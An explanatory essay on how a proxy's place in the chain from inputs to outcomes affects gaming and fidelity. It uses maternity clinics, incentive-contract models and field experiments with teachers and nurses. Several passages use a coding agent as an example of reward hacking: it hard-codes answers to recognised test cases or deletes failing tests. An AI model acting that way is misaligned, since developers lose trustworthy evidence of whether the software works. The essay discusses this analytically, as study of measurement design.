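# How a proxy's place in the causal chain, from inputs to outcomes, affects gaming and fidelity

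## Inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes, and what a proxy is

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot easily measure. Governments want capable adults and count exam passes. Hospitals want healthy patients and count how often staff follow a treatment guideline. Companies that train AI systems to program want software that works and count the automated tests the code passes. Once pay, funding or further training depends on a proxy, whoever produces it has a reason to raise it, and some ways of raising it do nothing for the goal.

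Proxies also differ in which stage they measure on the way from effort to result. The funder of a maternity clinic could count the midwives on the payroll, the procedures they follow, the births they attend or the mothers who give birth without serious bleeding. Each of these numbers can be gamed in different ways and leaves out different things. Evaluators of public and charitable programmes set out these stages in a standard diagram called the logic model.

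### The logic model

The W.K. Kellogg Foundation, an American charity, wrote its *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) largely for the groups it funds. The guide shows a logic model as five boxes in a row. Resources, or inputs, are the people, money and organisations a programme can draw on. Activities are what the programme does with them. Outputs are the direct products of the activities, such as services delivered. Outcomes are changes in participants' behaviour, knowledge, skills, status or level of functioning. Impact is change in whole organisations, communities or systems. The foundation places short-term outcomes at roughly one to three years, longer-term outcomes at four to six, and impact at seven to ten.

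Each arrow between the boxes of a logic model is a prediction: if the programme has these resources, it can carry out these activities; if it carries them out, it will deliver these products; and so on. Any of these predictions can turn out false. *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (2023), a short paper from INTRAC, a non-profit that trains aid organisations in evaluation, gives an example. A project buys seed, drives it out to farms and trains the farmers to plant it. Its outputs are seeds distributed and farmers trained. The outcomes are that the farmers plant, harvest, and eat or sell the crop, and the impact is that their families eventually live better. If the farmers leave the seed in the shed, the output figures do not change. INTRAC warns that an agency can rarely assume that well-delivered products will bring about the change it wants.

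Much of this thinking goes back to 1969, when the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) asked consultants to examine how it evaluated its projects. Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979), the consultants' own account, reports that plans were vague and that evaluators, lacking clear targets, fell back on their own ideas of good and bad and ended up in arguments. It also reports that managers justified projects by their ultimate benefits but did not want to answer for those benefits, because too much lay outside their control. Because they could not say what they should answer for instead, they accepted responsibility for no results.

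The remedy was a one-page table, the logical framework, whose four rows are inputs, outputs, purpose and goal. In the consultants' example of an education project, the inputs are training teachers and putting up a school (they counted activities as inputs). The outputs are trained teachers and an equipped building, the purpose is better education, and the goal is to meet local industry's need for skilled workers. The four columns hold a description of each row, the indicators that would show success, the means of verifying them, and the assumptions.

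The assumptions column lists the conditions that must hold for one row to lead to the next but that the manager cannot control. For example, someone who catches the eight o'clock bus will get to the office on time, provided that the bus does not break down and the traffic moves. In the consultants' rice project, trained farmers with seed, fertiliser and credit will grow more rice, provided that ten inches of rain fall between May and October.

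Practical Concepts Incorporated reasoned that because uncertainty grows with each step up the table, a manager who fails to produce the outputs must explain why, but need only do what a reasonable person would do to achieve the purpose. The framework therefore assigned blame as well as guiding planning. USAID introduced it in 30 country programmes in 1970 and 1971, and Canada's aid agency decided in 1975 to apply it worldwide.

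*Evaluating the quality of medical care* (Donabedian, 1966) set out a similar scheme for medicine three years before the USAID commission. It sorted the ways of judging care into structure, process and outcome. Structure, which corresponds roughly to inputs, covers the setting of care, including facilities, equipment, staff qualifications and how the institution is run. Process is what doctors do with patients, and outcome is recovery, restored function or survival.

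Donabedian also compared the strengths and weaknesses of structure, process and outcome as ways to assess care. Information about structure is concrete and easy to get, but nobody had firmly established how structure relates to good care or good results. Judgments of process are "less stable and less final" than measurements of outcome, yet they may be closer to what an assessor wants to know, which is whether doctors are practising medicine properly. Outcomes remain "the ultimate validators" of care, but many things besides medical care affect them, some take decades to appear, and a bad result does not show where the care went wrong. Fifty years later, Ayanian and Markel (2016) judged in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the triad was still informing efforts to improve care.

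The logic model proper reached many American officials in the 1990s, when the Government Performance and Results Act required federal managers to explain what the public got for its money. McLaughlin and Jordan (1999) wrote *Logic models* as a practical account for these managers. They explicitly put the customers a programme reaches in the middle of the chain, because resources turn into results only through people. They also divided outcomes into short-term, intermediate and long-term. For an energy research programme, these might be a laboratory prototype, a commercial-scale prototype and a cleaner environment. Their view of accountability resembles the one in the logical framework, except that accountability declines gradually along the chain instead of dropping at a single level. They argue that a programme should be held less accountable for a result once customers and partners influence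 it as much as the programme does.

### Where the links begin and end

These writers draw the boundaries between stages differently, and the differences are large enough to mislead anyone who compares findings across fields. If a training course leaves people knowing more than before, the W.K. Kellogg Foundation calls the new knowledge an outcome. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), the reference text for many government aid agencies, counts changes in knowledge, skills and abilities as outputs. It adds that outputs are within the control of the team doing the work, which overstates how much control a teacher has over what a class learns.

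The schemes also classify the teaching itself differently. It is an activity in the Kellogg scheme, an input in the logical framework, and part of the outputs in the University of Wisconsin Extension's *An expanded simple Logic Model*, which divides outputs into activities and participation. *Outcomes and Impacts of Development Interventions* (Belcher and Palenberg, 2018) reviewed representative sets of definitions of "outcome" and "impact", identified 16 distinct elements in them, and found that some definitions of the same word meant fundamentally different things. For simplicity, the INTRAC paper uses a rule of thumb: outputs are the products and services largely within an agency's control, impact is lasting or significant change in people's lives, and outcomes are everything in between.

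For the study of gaming, four links are enough, provided that their meanings stay fixed:

- An *input* is a resource that someone puts in, such as money, staff time, data or computing power.
- *Process* is what people or machines do with the inputs, such as the steps of a treatment or of a piece of reasoning.
- An *output* is the immediate product of the process.
- An *outcome* is the later change in the world for the sake of which someone wanted the output. It takes in what the guides call impact.

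Two examples, the maternity clinic and a coding agent, show the links side by side. At the clinic, the danger is haemorrhage, heavy bleeding after birth that can kill the mother. A coding agent is an AI system that receives a request such as a bug report, works through the program's files, changes them and returns a patch, a set of edits to the code. Programmers usually check a patch by running automated tests, small programs that call the code and compare its results with the expected ones.

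| Link | Maternity clinic | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Staff and drugs | Computing power |
| Process | Steps of the treatment guideline | Reasoning and edits |
| Output | Delivery attended | Patch that passes its tests |
| Outcome | Mother free of haemorrhage | Software that works for its users |

Every arrow in the table can fail. A well-staffed clinic may ignore the guideline. Midwives may follow the guideline and the mother may still haemorrhage, because haemorrhage sometimes happens without any mistake. A patch may pass every test and still crash on real customer data if the tests didn't cover data like that. Good outcomes can also occur without the earlier steps. Most mothers do not haemorrhage, even in poor clinics, so a count of healthy mothers is a less direct measure of the midwives' work than it looks.

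### Place depends on whose goal it is

Whether something is an output or an outcome depends on how much of the causal chain lies between it and the goal. A private tutor whose client wants a better exam result can treat the score as the outcome. A ministry of education that wants skilled adults has to treat the same score as an output, because it is a product of schooling that may or may not lead to skill ten years later.

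The same result can be an output for one organisation and an outcome for another, as INTRAC illustrates with eye surgery. For an organisation that operates on patients itself, the operations are the output and better sight is the outcome. For an organisation that trains surgeons in a partner agency, the training is the output, and the same operations, carried out to the same standard, are an outcome. The logical framework works the same way, in that a project manager's purpose, such as better education in one district, is one of the things a programme manager has to "produce" to reach a wider goal. Donabedian described care as an "unbroken chain" in which each end is a means to some further end, and he noted that health itself may be a means to something else.

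So a statement such as "this scheme pays for outcomes" has no definite meaning until someone names the goal. An agency can also make itself look better by describing its goal more modestly, so that its outputs count as outcomes. In the two running examples, the goals stay fixed as mothers not haemorrhaging and software working for the people who use it.

### Fidelity, gaming and the instrument

A proxy's *fidelity* is how closely its movements track movements in the goal. If haemorrhages fall in districts where clinics attend more deliveries, and rise where clinics attend fewer, then the number of deliveries attended has high fidelity. Economists distinguish two causes of low fidelity: distortion, where the measure rewards different actions from those that serve the goal, and noise, where the measure moves for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions.

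*Gaming* means raising the proxy through actions that do not serve the goal. A clinic that earns a fee per delivery can send a midwife into the room for the last five minutes and record the birth as attended. A coding agent that scores points for passing tests can write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, without fixing the bug. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system games the signal that its developers train or score it on. Gaming can reduce fidelity, since a proxy that tracked the goal well while nobody was paid for it may stop doing so once payment starts. The two are still separate properties, because random variation can ruin a proxy's fidelity even when nobody is gaming it.

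Gaming and fidelity also depend on the *instrument* that reads the measure, which may be a fixed rule, a person or a learned model. A clinic's haemorrhage rate might come from a midwife's estimate of blood loss or from a collecting bag with a printed scale. Both measure an outcome, but the bag's reading is harder to dispute. Likewise, a test suite, a human reviewer or another AI model can check a patch written by an AI model. The logical framework separates the instrument from the measure's place in the chain by listing the means of verification in their own column, across every row.

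Instruments can be wrong by a wide margin. Donabedian reports a check on one hospital whose pathologist had found hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb's lining, in 60 to 65 per cent of the tissue samples that surgeons had scraped from the womb. The true figure was between five and eight per cent. Anyone who used the pathologist's reports to judge whether those operations were justified would have been badly misled. The remedy would have been to read the slides more accurately, not to measure a different link in the chain. Deliberately altering the instrument or the record is called tampering, and it can happen at any link.

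The time horizon over which an agent is optimised is separate from the proxy's place in the causal chain. A developer can reward a coding agent for passing tests after a single edit or at the end of a day's work. Both measures are outputs, but the agent rewarded at the end of the day learns to plan over a much longer sequence of actions.

### "Outcome" in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use some of the same words in other senses. Suppose a developer trains a language model to solve mathematics problems and rewards it whenever its final answer matches the answer key, whatever the working looks like. Researchers call this *outcome supervision*, as opposed to process supervision, which gives feedback on each step. In an evaluator's terms a final answer is an output, since it is the immediate product of the reasoning. The outcome would be whatever the answer was for: the bridge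 that stands, the dose that suits the patient. The same goes for a coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests. Its developers would say that they train it on outcomes, and a USAID project officer would say that they train it on outputs. (The word "input" shifts too. To a machine-learning researcher it usually means the text or data that a model receives, and only rarely the computing power behind it.)

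Health researchers and machine-learning researchers use "outcome" for different links in the chain. When health researchers compare process measures with outcome measures, they usually compare guideline steps with what happens to patients, skipping outputs. Donabedian's triad has no separate category for outputs, and he classed intermediate ends as process. When machine-learning researchers compare process with outcome supervision, they compare reasoning steps with final answers, not with what happens when someone uses those answers. A result in favour of "outcomes" in one field therefore does not automatically support a claim about "outcomes" in the other. Below, "outcome supervision" keeps its machine-learning meaning, and "outcome" on its own always means the later change in the world.

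USAID's old arrangement shows why it is hard to choose a link. It was fair to hold managers accountable for outputs because they controlled them, but the agency valued outputs only as a means to the results further up the table, which also depended on rain, prices and other people's decisions. Anyone who attaches a reward to a measure faces a similar choice, and the person or system being rewarded may also look for the easiest way to raise the number. Which links in the chain are hard to game in this way, and how much fidelity does a funder or developer lose by choosing them?

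## Why a measure's place in the chain affects gaming and fidelity

Even without gaming, a measure's fidelity depends on how far it is from the outcome. It therefore helps to work out how much distance alone reduces fidelity before anyone acts on the measure.

### Fidelity when nobody games the measure

Suppose that at a large set of maternity clinics each stage depends on the stage before it and on luck. To keep the arithmetic easy, put every quantity on a scale with mean zero and variance one. Let the luck at each stage be normally distributed and independent of everything earlier, and let neighbouring stages have a correlation of 0.8. Then:

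output = 0.8 × process + luck

outcome = 0.8 × output + luck

Substituting the first line into the second gives outcome = 0.64 × process + luck. Since the luck is independent of process, 0.64 is also the correlation between process and outcome. For inputs, one stage further back, the correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. In a linear Gaussian chain like this one, the correlation between any stage and the outcome is the product of the correlations for each step between them. Squaring a stage's correlation with the outcome gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the stage accounts for: 64 per cent for outputs, 41 per cent for process and 26 per cent for inputs.

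Real links differ in strength, and one weak link can matter more than a measure's distance from the outcome. If the correlation between output and outcome is 0.3 and the other two links have correlations of 0.9, then output, process and input correlate with the outcome at 0.30, 0.27 and 0.24. A funder who switches from counting midwives to counting deliveries gains almost no fidelity. If the weak link is instead between input and process, the figures are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.24, and the funder gets most of the possible improvement by moving one step, from input to process.

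The product rule assumes that earlier stages affect the outcome only through the stages in between, and that each stage is measured perfectly. If wealth gives a district both more midwives and healthier mothers, staffing will correlate with the outcome more strongly than the rule predicts. An imperfect record acts as an extra link with its own correlation. A haemorrhage register that correlates at 0.6 with actual haemorrhages tracks the outcome less closely than a perfect record of procedure, which correlates at 0.64, even though the register nominally measures the outcome itself.

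Correlation is also symmetric, so if process correlates with the outcome at 0.64, the outcome is an equally imperfect measure of how the midwives worked. A health ministry that wants to forecast haemorrhages should measure late in the chain, but one that wants to judge midwives may do better to watch them work, as Donabedian suspected.

### Pushing on a measure

These correlations describe clinics whose pay does not depend on their numbers, and tying pay to the numbers changes why they move. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways optimising a proxy can break its statistical relationship with a goal. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that such relationships tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The mechanism that depends most on a measure's place in the chain is *causal Goodhart*, in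 which someone raises the measure through an intervention that has no causal path to the goal.

If districts where midwives attend more deliveries have fewer haemorrhages, attendance may prevent bleeding, or wealthy districts may be able to afford more midwives and also have better-fed mothers. Either explanation can produce the correlation, but paying per attended delivery helps mothers only if attendance prevents bleeding. Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, the laboratory readings that stand in for survival in drug trials.

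Even when a measure affects an outcome, raising the measure may not improve the outcome. Attendance normally prevents bleeding because the midwife is there for hours, notices trouble and gives a drug. A midwife who comes in only for the last five minutes does none of that. The old correlation came from clinics that raised attendance in the usual way, so it does not predict what happens when clinics raise it through such brief visits. AI researchers use causal influence diagrams to work out which variables an agent benefits from controlling.

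Gaming lowers a measure's correlation with the outcome only if some clinics game more than others. Suppose clinics pad their procedure records, and the padding varies across clinics as much as actual use of the procedure does and is unrelated to it. The correlation then falls from 0.64 to 0.45. If every clinic pads by the same amount, the correlation stays at 0.64, although the average record has improved and the mothers have gained nothing. An auditor who compares clinics in a single year would miss this, but could detect it by tracking average records and outcomes over time.

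A measure that correlates highly with the goal in ordinary data can still fail under heavy optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long, and a correlation calculated mostly from ordinary cases provides little information about the tail.

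### Empty compliance, case selection and tampering

Agents have at least three ways to improve a measure without helping the goal, and the measure's place in the chain affects how easy each one is.

Empty compliance is easiest early in the chain. A clinic paid for employing midwives can give them nothing to do, and one paid for following a guideline can carry out each step quickly and badly. The further a measure is from the outcome, the more causal links can fail after the agent has met the requirement. Fewer links remain after an output, but they can still fail. Holmström (2016) recounts in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, how managers at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. The accounts counted as sales and earned bonuses, but because nobody used them, they brought the bank only about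 2.6 million dollars in profit, against 185 million in penalties. An agent can comply emptily with a measure of the outcome itself only if the measure covers just part of what the principal wanted.

Gaming a measure by selecting cases is easiest at the outcome end of the chain. Whether a mother haemorrhages depends partly on her health before she arrives, so a clinic can lower its haemorrhage rate by sending risky pregnancies elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as a *cobra effect*, in which the agent changes a cause of the measure that the principal overlooked. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Selection does much less for a procedure score, because a midwife can follow most of the steps whether the mother is healthy or sick. It also requires some control over which cases the agent takes.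 A coding agent can select cases if it may hand difficult bugs back to a human, but not if it must attempt every task it receives.

Tampering depends more on who keeps or handles the record than on a measure's place in the chain. Midwives usually fill in their own procedure charts, and they may also estimate the blood loss. A coding agent with permission to edit the test files can delete a failing test. In Atlanta's public schools, Holmström reports, an investigation found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 competency test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. A test score is an output, but the teachers could alter it because they handled the answer sheets. Early measures are often more exposed to tampering because the people who do the work tend to record how they did it.

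The outcome measure thus prevents most empty compliance, but it encourages selection and is more affected by luck. Economists have a model that puts such advantages and drawbacks on the same scale.

### Distortion and risk

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two quantities, distortion and risk. Feltham and Xie had built a closely related model in 1994. In its simplest version, a funder (the principal) pays a clinic (the agent), which decides how much effort to put into each of several actions. Call the list of efforts a. The list f gives each action's effect on the outcome, and the list g gives its effect on the measure:

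outcome: y = f·a + noise

measure: p = g·a + noise with variance σ²

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. The funder pays a fixed sum plus b for every unit of p. Effort costs the clinic half the sum of the squared efforts, so each extra unit of an action costs more than the last. The clinic also dislikes unpredictable income, which lowers the value of that income to the clinic by ½rb²σ², where r is its aversion to risk.

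For each action, the clinic compares the extra pay from more effort, b times that action's entry in g, with the extra cost, which equals the effort already going into the action. It adds effort until the two are equal, so its efforts are a = bg. The clinic doesn't consider the list f when making this choice.

The funder can predict those efforts and choose b accordingly. The surplus that the two sides have to share is the value of the outcome minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk. (The fixed sum only moves money between them.) Putting in a = bg gives:

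surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|² − ½b²rσ²

Here |g|² is the sum of the squared entries of g. The surplus is largest when:

b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

and at that pay rate it equals:

(f·g)² / (2(|g|² + rσ²))

Distortion enters through f·g. If the two lists point in the same direction, the clinic does the right things in the right proportions. Otherwise it puts effort into the wrong things, and the funder's best response is to pay less per unit. Risk enters through rσ² and also lowers the best pay rate. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) had shown that the two problems are separate, because a contract based on something other than the principal's objective generally falls short of the ideal even if the agent does not mind risk.

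The formula does not include noise in the outcome, and in this respect distortion differs from correlation. Healthy mothers tend to go home early and seldom bleed, so short stays may correlate well with good outcomes. But a clinic that earns money for short stays can discharge everyone early. Luck in which mothers the clinic treats affects both stays and outcomes, but discharging mothers early does not improve their outcomes. In that case f·g is zero and the measure is worthless as a basis for pay, even if it correlated well with outcomes beforehand.

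### A worked example

Suppose the clinic can take three actions: care that the guideline lists, such as giving a drug after the birth; care that no guideline captures, such as noticing that a mother looks pale; and gaming. The two kinds of care help mothers equally and gaming does not help them, so f = (1, 1, 0). If the funder could see and pay for everything, the clinic would put one unit into each kind of care, and the surplus would be 2 in value minus 1 in effort, or 1.

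A procedure score counts listed care but not unlisted care, and a clinic can raise it by charting steps that nobody carried out properly, so g = (1, 0, 1). If the score has no noise, f·g is 1, |g|² is 2, and the best pay rate is one half. The clinic then puts half a unit into listed care, half a unit into gaming and nothing into unlisted care. The surplus is 0.25, a quarter of the maximum.

Now suppose the funder pays for the haemorrhage rate, scored so that fewer haemorrhages earn more. The measure responds to both kinds of care and, we assume for now, not to gaming, so g = (1, 1, 0), but luck also affects it. The surplus is 2/(2 + rσ²), which reaches the full 1 when there is no noise and falls as noise grows, dropping below 0.25 when rσ² exceeds 6. When rσ² is 6, the funder pays a rate of only one quarter, and the cost of risk is three times the cost of the care.

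If the clinic can also turn risky mothers away, the outcome measure becomes g = (1, 1, 1) and the surplus falls to 2/(3 + rσ²). The procedure score now wins as soon as rσ² exceeds 5. (It makes no difference that the gaming here is selection rather than false charting. Two separate gaming actions would give the same figures.)

| Measure | rσ² = 0 | rσ² = 2 | rσ² = 5 | rσ² = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
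| Procedure score, noiseless | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome, no selection | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Outcome, with selection | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The columns refer to the noise in the outcome measure. The thresholds of 5 and 6 depend on the numbers chosen for the example and don't apply to any actual clinic. But the example shows that a noisy late measure can beat a perfectly precise early one by a wide margin, and that adding a way to select cases narrows this lead without necessarily reversing it.

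### When a second measure adds information

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows when a funder who already pays for one link in the chain can gain by also measuring another. In its model, an agent makes one kind of effort, which the principal cannot see. Adding a second signal to the contract makes both sides better off if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the first does not. Economists call this the *informativeness principle*.

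Holmström's insurance example works like a short causal chain. A homeowner can take precautions against burglary, but they don't affect how much burglars take if a burglary happens anyway. A burglary is therefore evidence about the owner's care, and the size of the loss adds no further information. The insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any burglary and cover the rest of the loss, even though the loss is the outcome people care about.

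By the same reasoning, if a funder could see exactly how midwives treated each mother, the haemorrhage rate would add no information about their effort. Basing pay on it would only make their pay depend more on luck. This holds only if the process record is complete. In the worked example, the procedure score misses unlisted care and rises with false charting, so the haemorrhage rate does add information. A principal therefore learns more from a late measure when an early one is easier to game.

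By the same principle, evidence about process can also improve a contract that pays for outcomes. Holmström considers a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. The contract improves if the owner can find out whether the failed part was one the repairman looks after. A noisy signal still has some value if it costs nothing to collect, and Holmström concludes that "even the most casual supervision" can benefit both sides.

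In his Nobel lecture, Holmström argues that people should be paid on the most informative measure available, which conflicts with USAID's old rule that managers answer for the outputs they control. A clinic does not control the haemorrhage rate at a neighbouring clinic, but if both serve similar mothers, comparing their rates helps to separate bad luck from bad care.

*Moral hazard and observability* leaves open how much a signal is worth, which matters when collecting it costs money. It also allows the contract to take any form. Holmström notes that an informative signal may not improve the contract if the principal must use a simple one, such as a straight-line bonus.

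### When tasks compete for attention

The three-action model makes distorted pay look safer than it is. In that model, effort on one action doesn't make the others harder, so rewarding listed care wastes effort on gaming but takes nothing away from unlisted care. In practice, midwives have limited hours, so listed care can take time from unlisted care. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modeled tasks that compete for the agent's attention and found that the best reward for a perfectly good measure can be zero.

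Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without that care, and that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, he does that amount and divides his time as the owner asks. If the owner offers even a small bonus for finishing on time, every hour of careful work costs the builder some of the bonus, so he moves all his attention to speed. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the builder does not mind risk.

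This result depends heavily on the strong assumption that the job is worthless without the unmeasured care. The more general finding is that rewards for one task should be weaker when competing tasks are hard to measure. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, a bonus for basic skills becomes more attractive. Whether paying a midwife for a guideline step harms the rest of her work depends on whether doing the step well takes time away from the mother or keeps the midwife at her side.

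Holmström and Milgrom cite evidence from two industries. In electronics, how hard managers found it to measure individual sales best predicted whether a company used its own sales staff or independent agents. In fast food, franchise owners keep at least 90 per cent of each extra sale, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither study was an experiment, and other explanations could also fit.

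### Limits of the model

Baker's framework assumes that the funder knows every action open to the clinic. Suppose she believes the clinic cannot select its patients, sees no noise in the haemorrhage rate and sets the pay rate at 1, expecting a surplus of 1. If the clinic then discovers that it can turn risky mothers away, it adds a unit of selection and the surplus falls to 0.5. Had she expected selection, she would have set the pay rate at two thirds and kept a surplus of 0.67. An agent that searches harder for such actions will find more of them, so a measure's distortion can grow while its definition stays the same. The framework's assumption is a serious gap for AI systems, which can try far more ways of raising a score than their developers can list in advance. Some economists look for contracts that still work when the principal does not know the agent's options. In his lecture, Holmström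 singles out a 2015 paper by Carroll on contracts that guarantee the principal a minimum payoff in a largely unknown environment.

Tampering also fits the model badly. It can be included as an action that raises the measure without improving the outcome, but the model assumes every action takes as much effort as honest work, and editing a file may take seconds. If tampering takes a hundredth as much effort as care, the surplus from a noiseless outcome measure drops from 1 to about 0.02, and the best pay rate is close to zero. In that case, the funder should fix the instrument before worrying about which link in the chain to measure.

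The model also takes noise as given. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies an agent who can freely gamble with results, for instance to reach a bonus threshold, and shows that the need to discourage gambling changes the best contract. The evidence that noise affects pay as predicted is also weak. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) describes the standard test, which checks whether firms use less incentive pay in more uncertain settings. Studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchises have often failed to find that pattern, and some have found the opposite. One possible reason is that employers in uncertain settings do not know which steps to ask for, so they have to pay for results.

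For an AI system in training, r has no literal meaning because a language model has no income. Noise in the reward still matters because developers need more attempts to tell good behaviour from lucky behaviour. The comparison between distortion and noise therefore still applies, but the thresholds in the example do not.

### Separating the link from the instrument

In the model, g describes a measure as someone actually reads it, so it depends on both the link and the instrument. A new instrument can therefore reverse the ranking of two links. If an observer in the delivery room who cannot be fooled replaces the midwives' own charts, the procedure score changes from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0) and its surplus doubles to 0.5. The outcome measure without selection then beats it only when rσ² is below 2, instead of 6. If a reviewer scores outcomes and a well-written report sways the reviewer three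 times as strongly as good care does, the outcome measure becomes (1, 1, 3). Even with no noise, its surplus is then 0.18, below the original procedure score's 0.25.

Learned instruments make this more likely, because they can pick up features that nobody chose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example involving a reward model, which is a model trained to score another model's answers. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training against it would then produce longer answers that are no better. This weakness is in the instrument itself, and could appear whether the reward model scores final answers or individual steps of reasoning.

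Many comparisons between links in the chain also change the instrument used to measure them. A developer may use a learned model to score reasoning steps and a fixed answer key to score final answers. A hospital may take procedure scores from its own staff's notes and deaths from a public register. If the earlier measure is easier to game, the cause could be its place in the chain or an instrument that is easier to influence. A cleaner test would have the same reviewer score the steps for one group and the final answers for another, or would vary the link and the instrument separately.

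## Rewarding inputs: money, time, attendance and computing power

Contracts that pay for inputs are usually the easiest to check. A funder who pays a clinic for each midwife on its staff can compare the payroll with bank records and settle the bill without waiting for any births. Inputs also exist before anyone uses them, so a funder or regulator can act on them early.

The drawback is that a clinic can comply without helping anyone, since it earns the same whether or not its midwives have anything to do. It also has no reason to manage with fewer of them. Paying for an input helps mothers only if the clinic was short of it and the staff put it to good use without further reward. Two experiments in Udaipur, a district in Rajasthan, India, show how much the results depend on these conditions and on who enforces the rule.

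### Teachers and cameras

Seva Mandir, an Indian non-profit organisation, ran about 150 village schools with one teacher each. When the teacher stayed away, the school closed, and in August 2003 the teacher absence rate was 44 per cent. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) examines what happened when Seva Mandir gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools and based their pay on the attendance recorded in the photographs.

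A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each school day. The camera stamped each picture with the date and time, and heavy tape and a seal protected its clock. A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers earned 500 rupees a month for attending up to ten days, plus 50 rupees for each further day. In 56 comparison schools, teachers earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month and got the usual reminders to come to work. Over 30 months of unannounced visits, teachers were absent 21 per cent of the time in the camera schools and 42 per cent in the comparison schools.

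Teachers could have gamed the cameras by turning up only for the two photographs, but few did. Duflo and colleagues had both photographs and an unannounced visit for 1,337 school days. On 54 of those days (4 per cent), the teacher was missing during the visit but present in valid photographs taken before and after it. The opposite error was more common. On 13 per cent of the days, visitors found the school open but the photographs did not earn the teacher credit, often because they were less than five hours apart.

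The visitors also found no sign that teachers were coming to school but teaching less, the danger that Holmström and Milgrom's theory of competing tasks describes. When schools were open, teachers in the camera and comparison groups were equally likely to be in the classroom, to be using the blackboard and to be talking to pupils. Because the camera schools opened more often, their pupils received about 30 per cent more teaching time. After a year, their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Pupils had to show that they were ready before moving on to government schools. By February 2006, 26 per cent of pupils in the camera schools had moved, against 16 per cent in the comparison schools.

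Interviews with 15 of the teachers suggest why paying for attendance was enough. The teachers gave up a day of other work or leisure to come to school, but once there, they followed a fixed routine of reading and arithmetic that took little preparation. In a school where good lessons need hours of planning at home, the same payment might achieve much less.

The pay seems to have mattered more than the monitoring. A teacher who had missed most of a month could no longer earn anything extra by coming in, although the camera still recorded her. When a new month began and the count of days attended restarted, attendance among these teachers jumped by 46 percentage points in one estimate. There was no jump among teachers who had already passed ten days.

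The experiment also shows that a poor measure of an input can hide its strong link to an outcome. At the first follow-up test, Duflo and colleagues compared pupils' scores with how often each camera school had opened. The estimated difference in scores between a school that always opened and one that never did was 0.39 standard deviations when they measured opening with occasional unannounced visits, and 0.87 when they used the daily camera records. By the second test, they had enough visits for the two methods to give similar estimates.

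Seva Mandir kept the scheme going. After four years, attendance was 72 per cent in the camera schools and 61 per cent in the others, so the gap had roughly halved.

### Nurses and exemptions

Seva Mandir then helped the government try something similar with nurses at rural health centres in the same district, as Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) report in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*. In the main experiment, Seva Mandir monitored nurses every Monday at 33 randomly chosen centres with one nurse each, and 39 similar centres served as the comparison. Three times a day, the nurse had to sign a register fixed to the wall and stamp it with a password-protected machine that printed the date and time. The district's chief health officer announced that any nurse absent for more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and that a second such month would lead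 to suspension.

The scheme raised attendance at first. From May to October 2006, unannounced visitors found the nurse present on 59 per cent of Mondays at monitored centres and 30 per cent at comparison centres. From November to the following June, the figure was 43 per cent in both groups. Among nurses on yearly contracts, whom Seva Mandir monitored in a second group of centres, the gain lasted longer but had also disappeared by the summer of 2007.

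As the nurses stopped coming, the registers showed more "exempt days", on which a nurse was officially working elsewhere and counted as present, but no rise in absences. Her supervisors at a larger health centre were supposed to verify these exemptions, and the centre was also responsible for cutting her pay. Banerjee and colleagues found that nurses were claiming more surveys, immunisation visits and other field work that nobody could check, but were not reporting more meetings. The supervisors would not share their own list of exemptions.

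The registers also showed more days lost to machine problems, and some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until a monitor replaced it, and the monitor could not replace it if she was absent.

The nurses were tampering with the instrument, while their supervisors either approved false exemptions or let them pass. Banerjee and colleagues think the officials did this because they were under pressure from both sides. The head of the district had come up with the scheme, so the health administration could hardly refuse it, but it also had to face the nurses' complaints. Generous exemptions let the officials comply on paper. A funder who relies on an intermediary to enforce a measure therefore has to ask what the intermediary gains from enforcing it.

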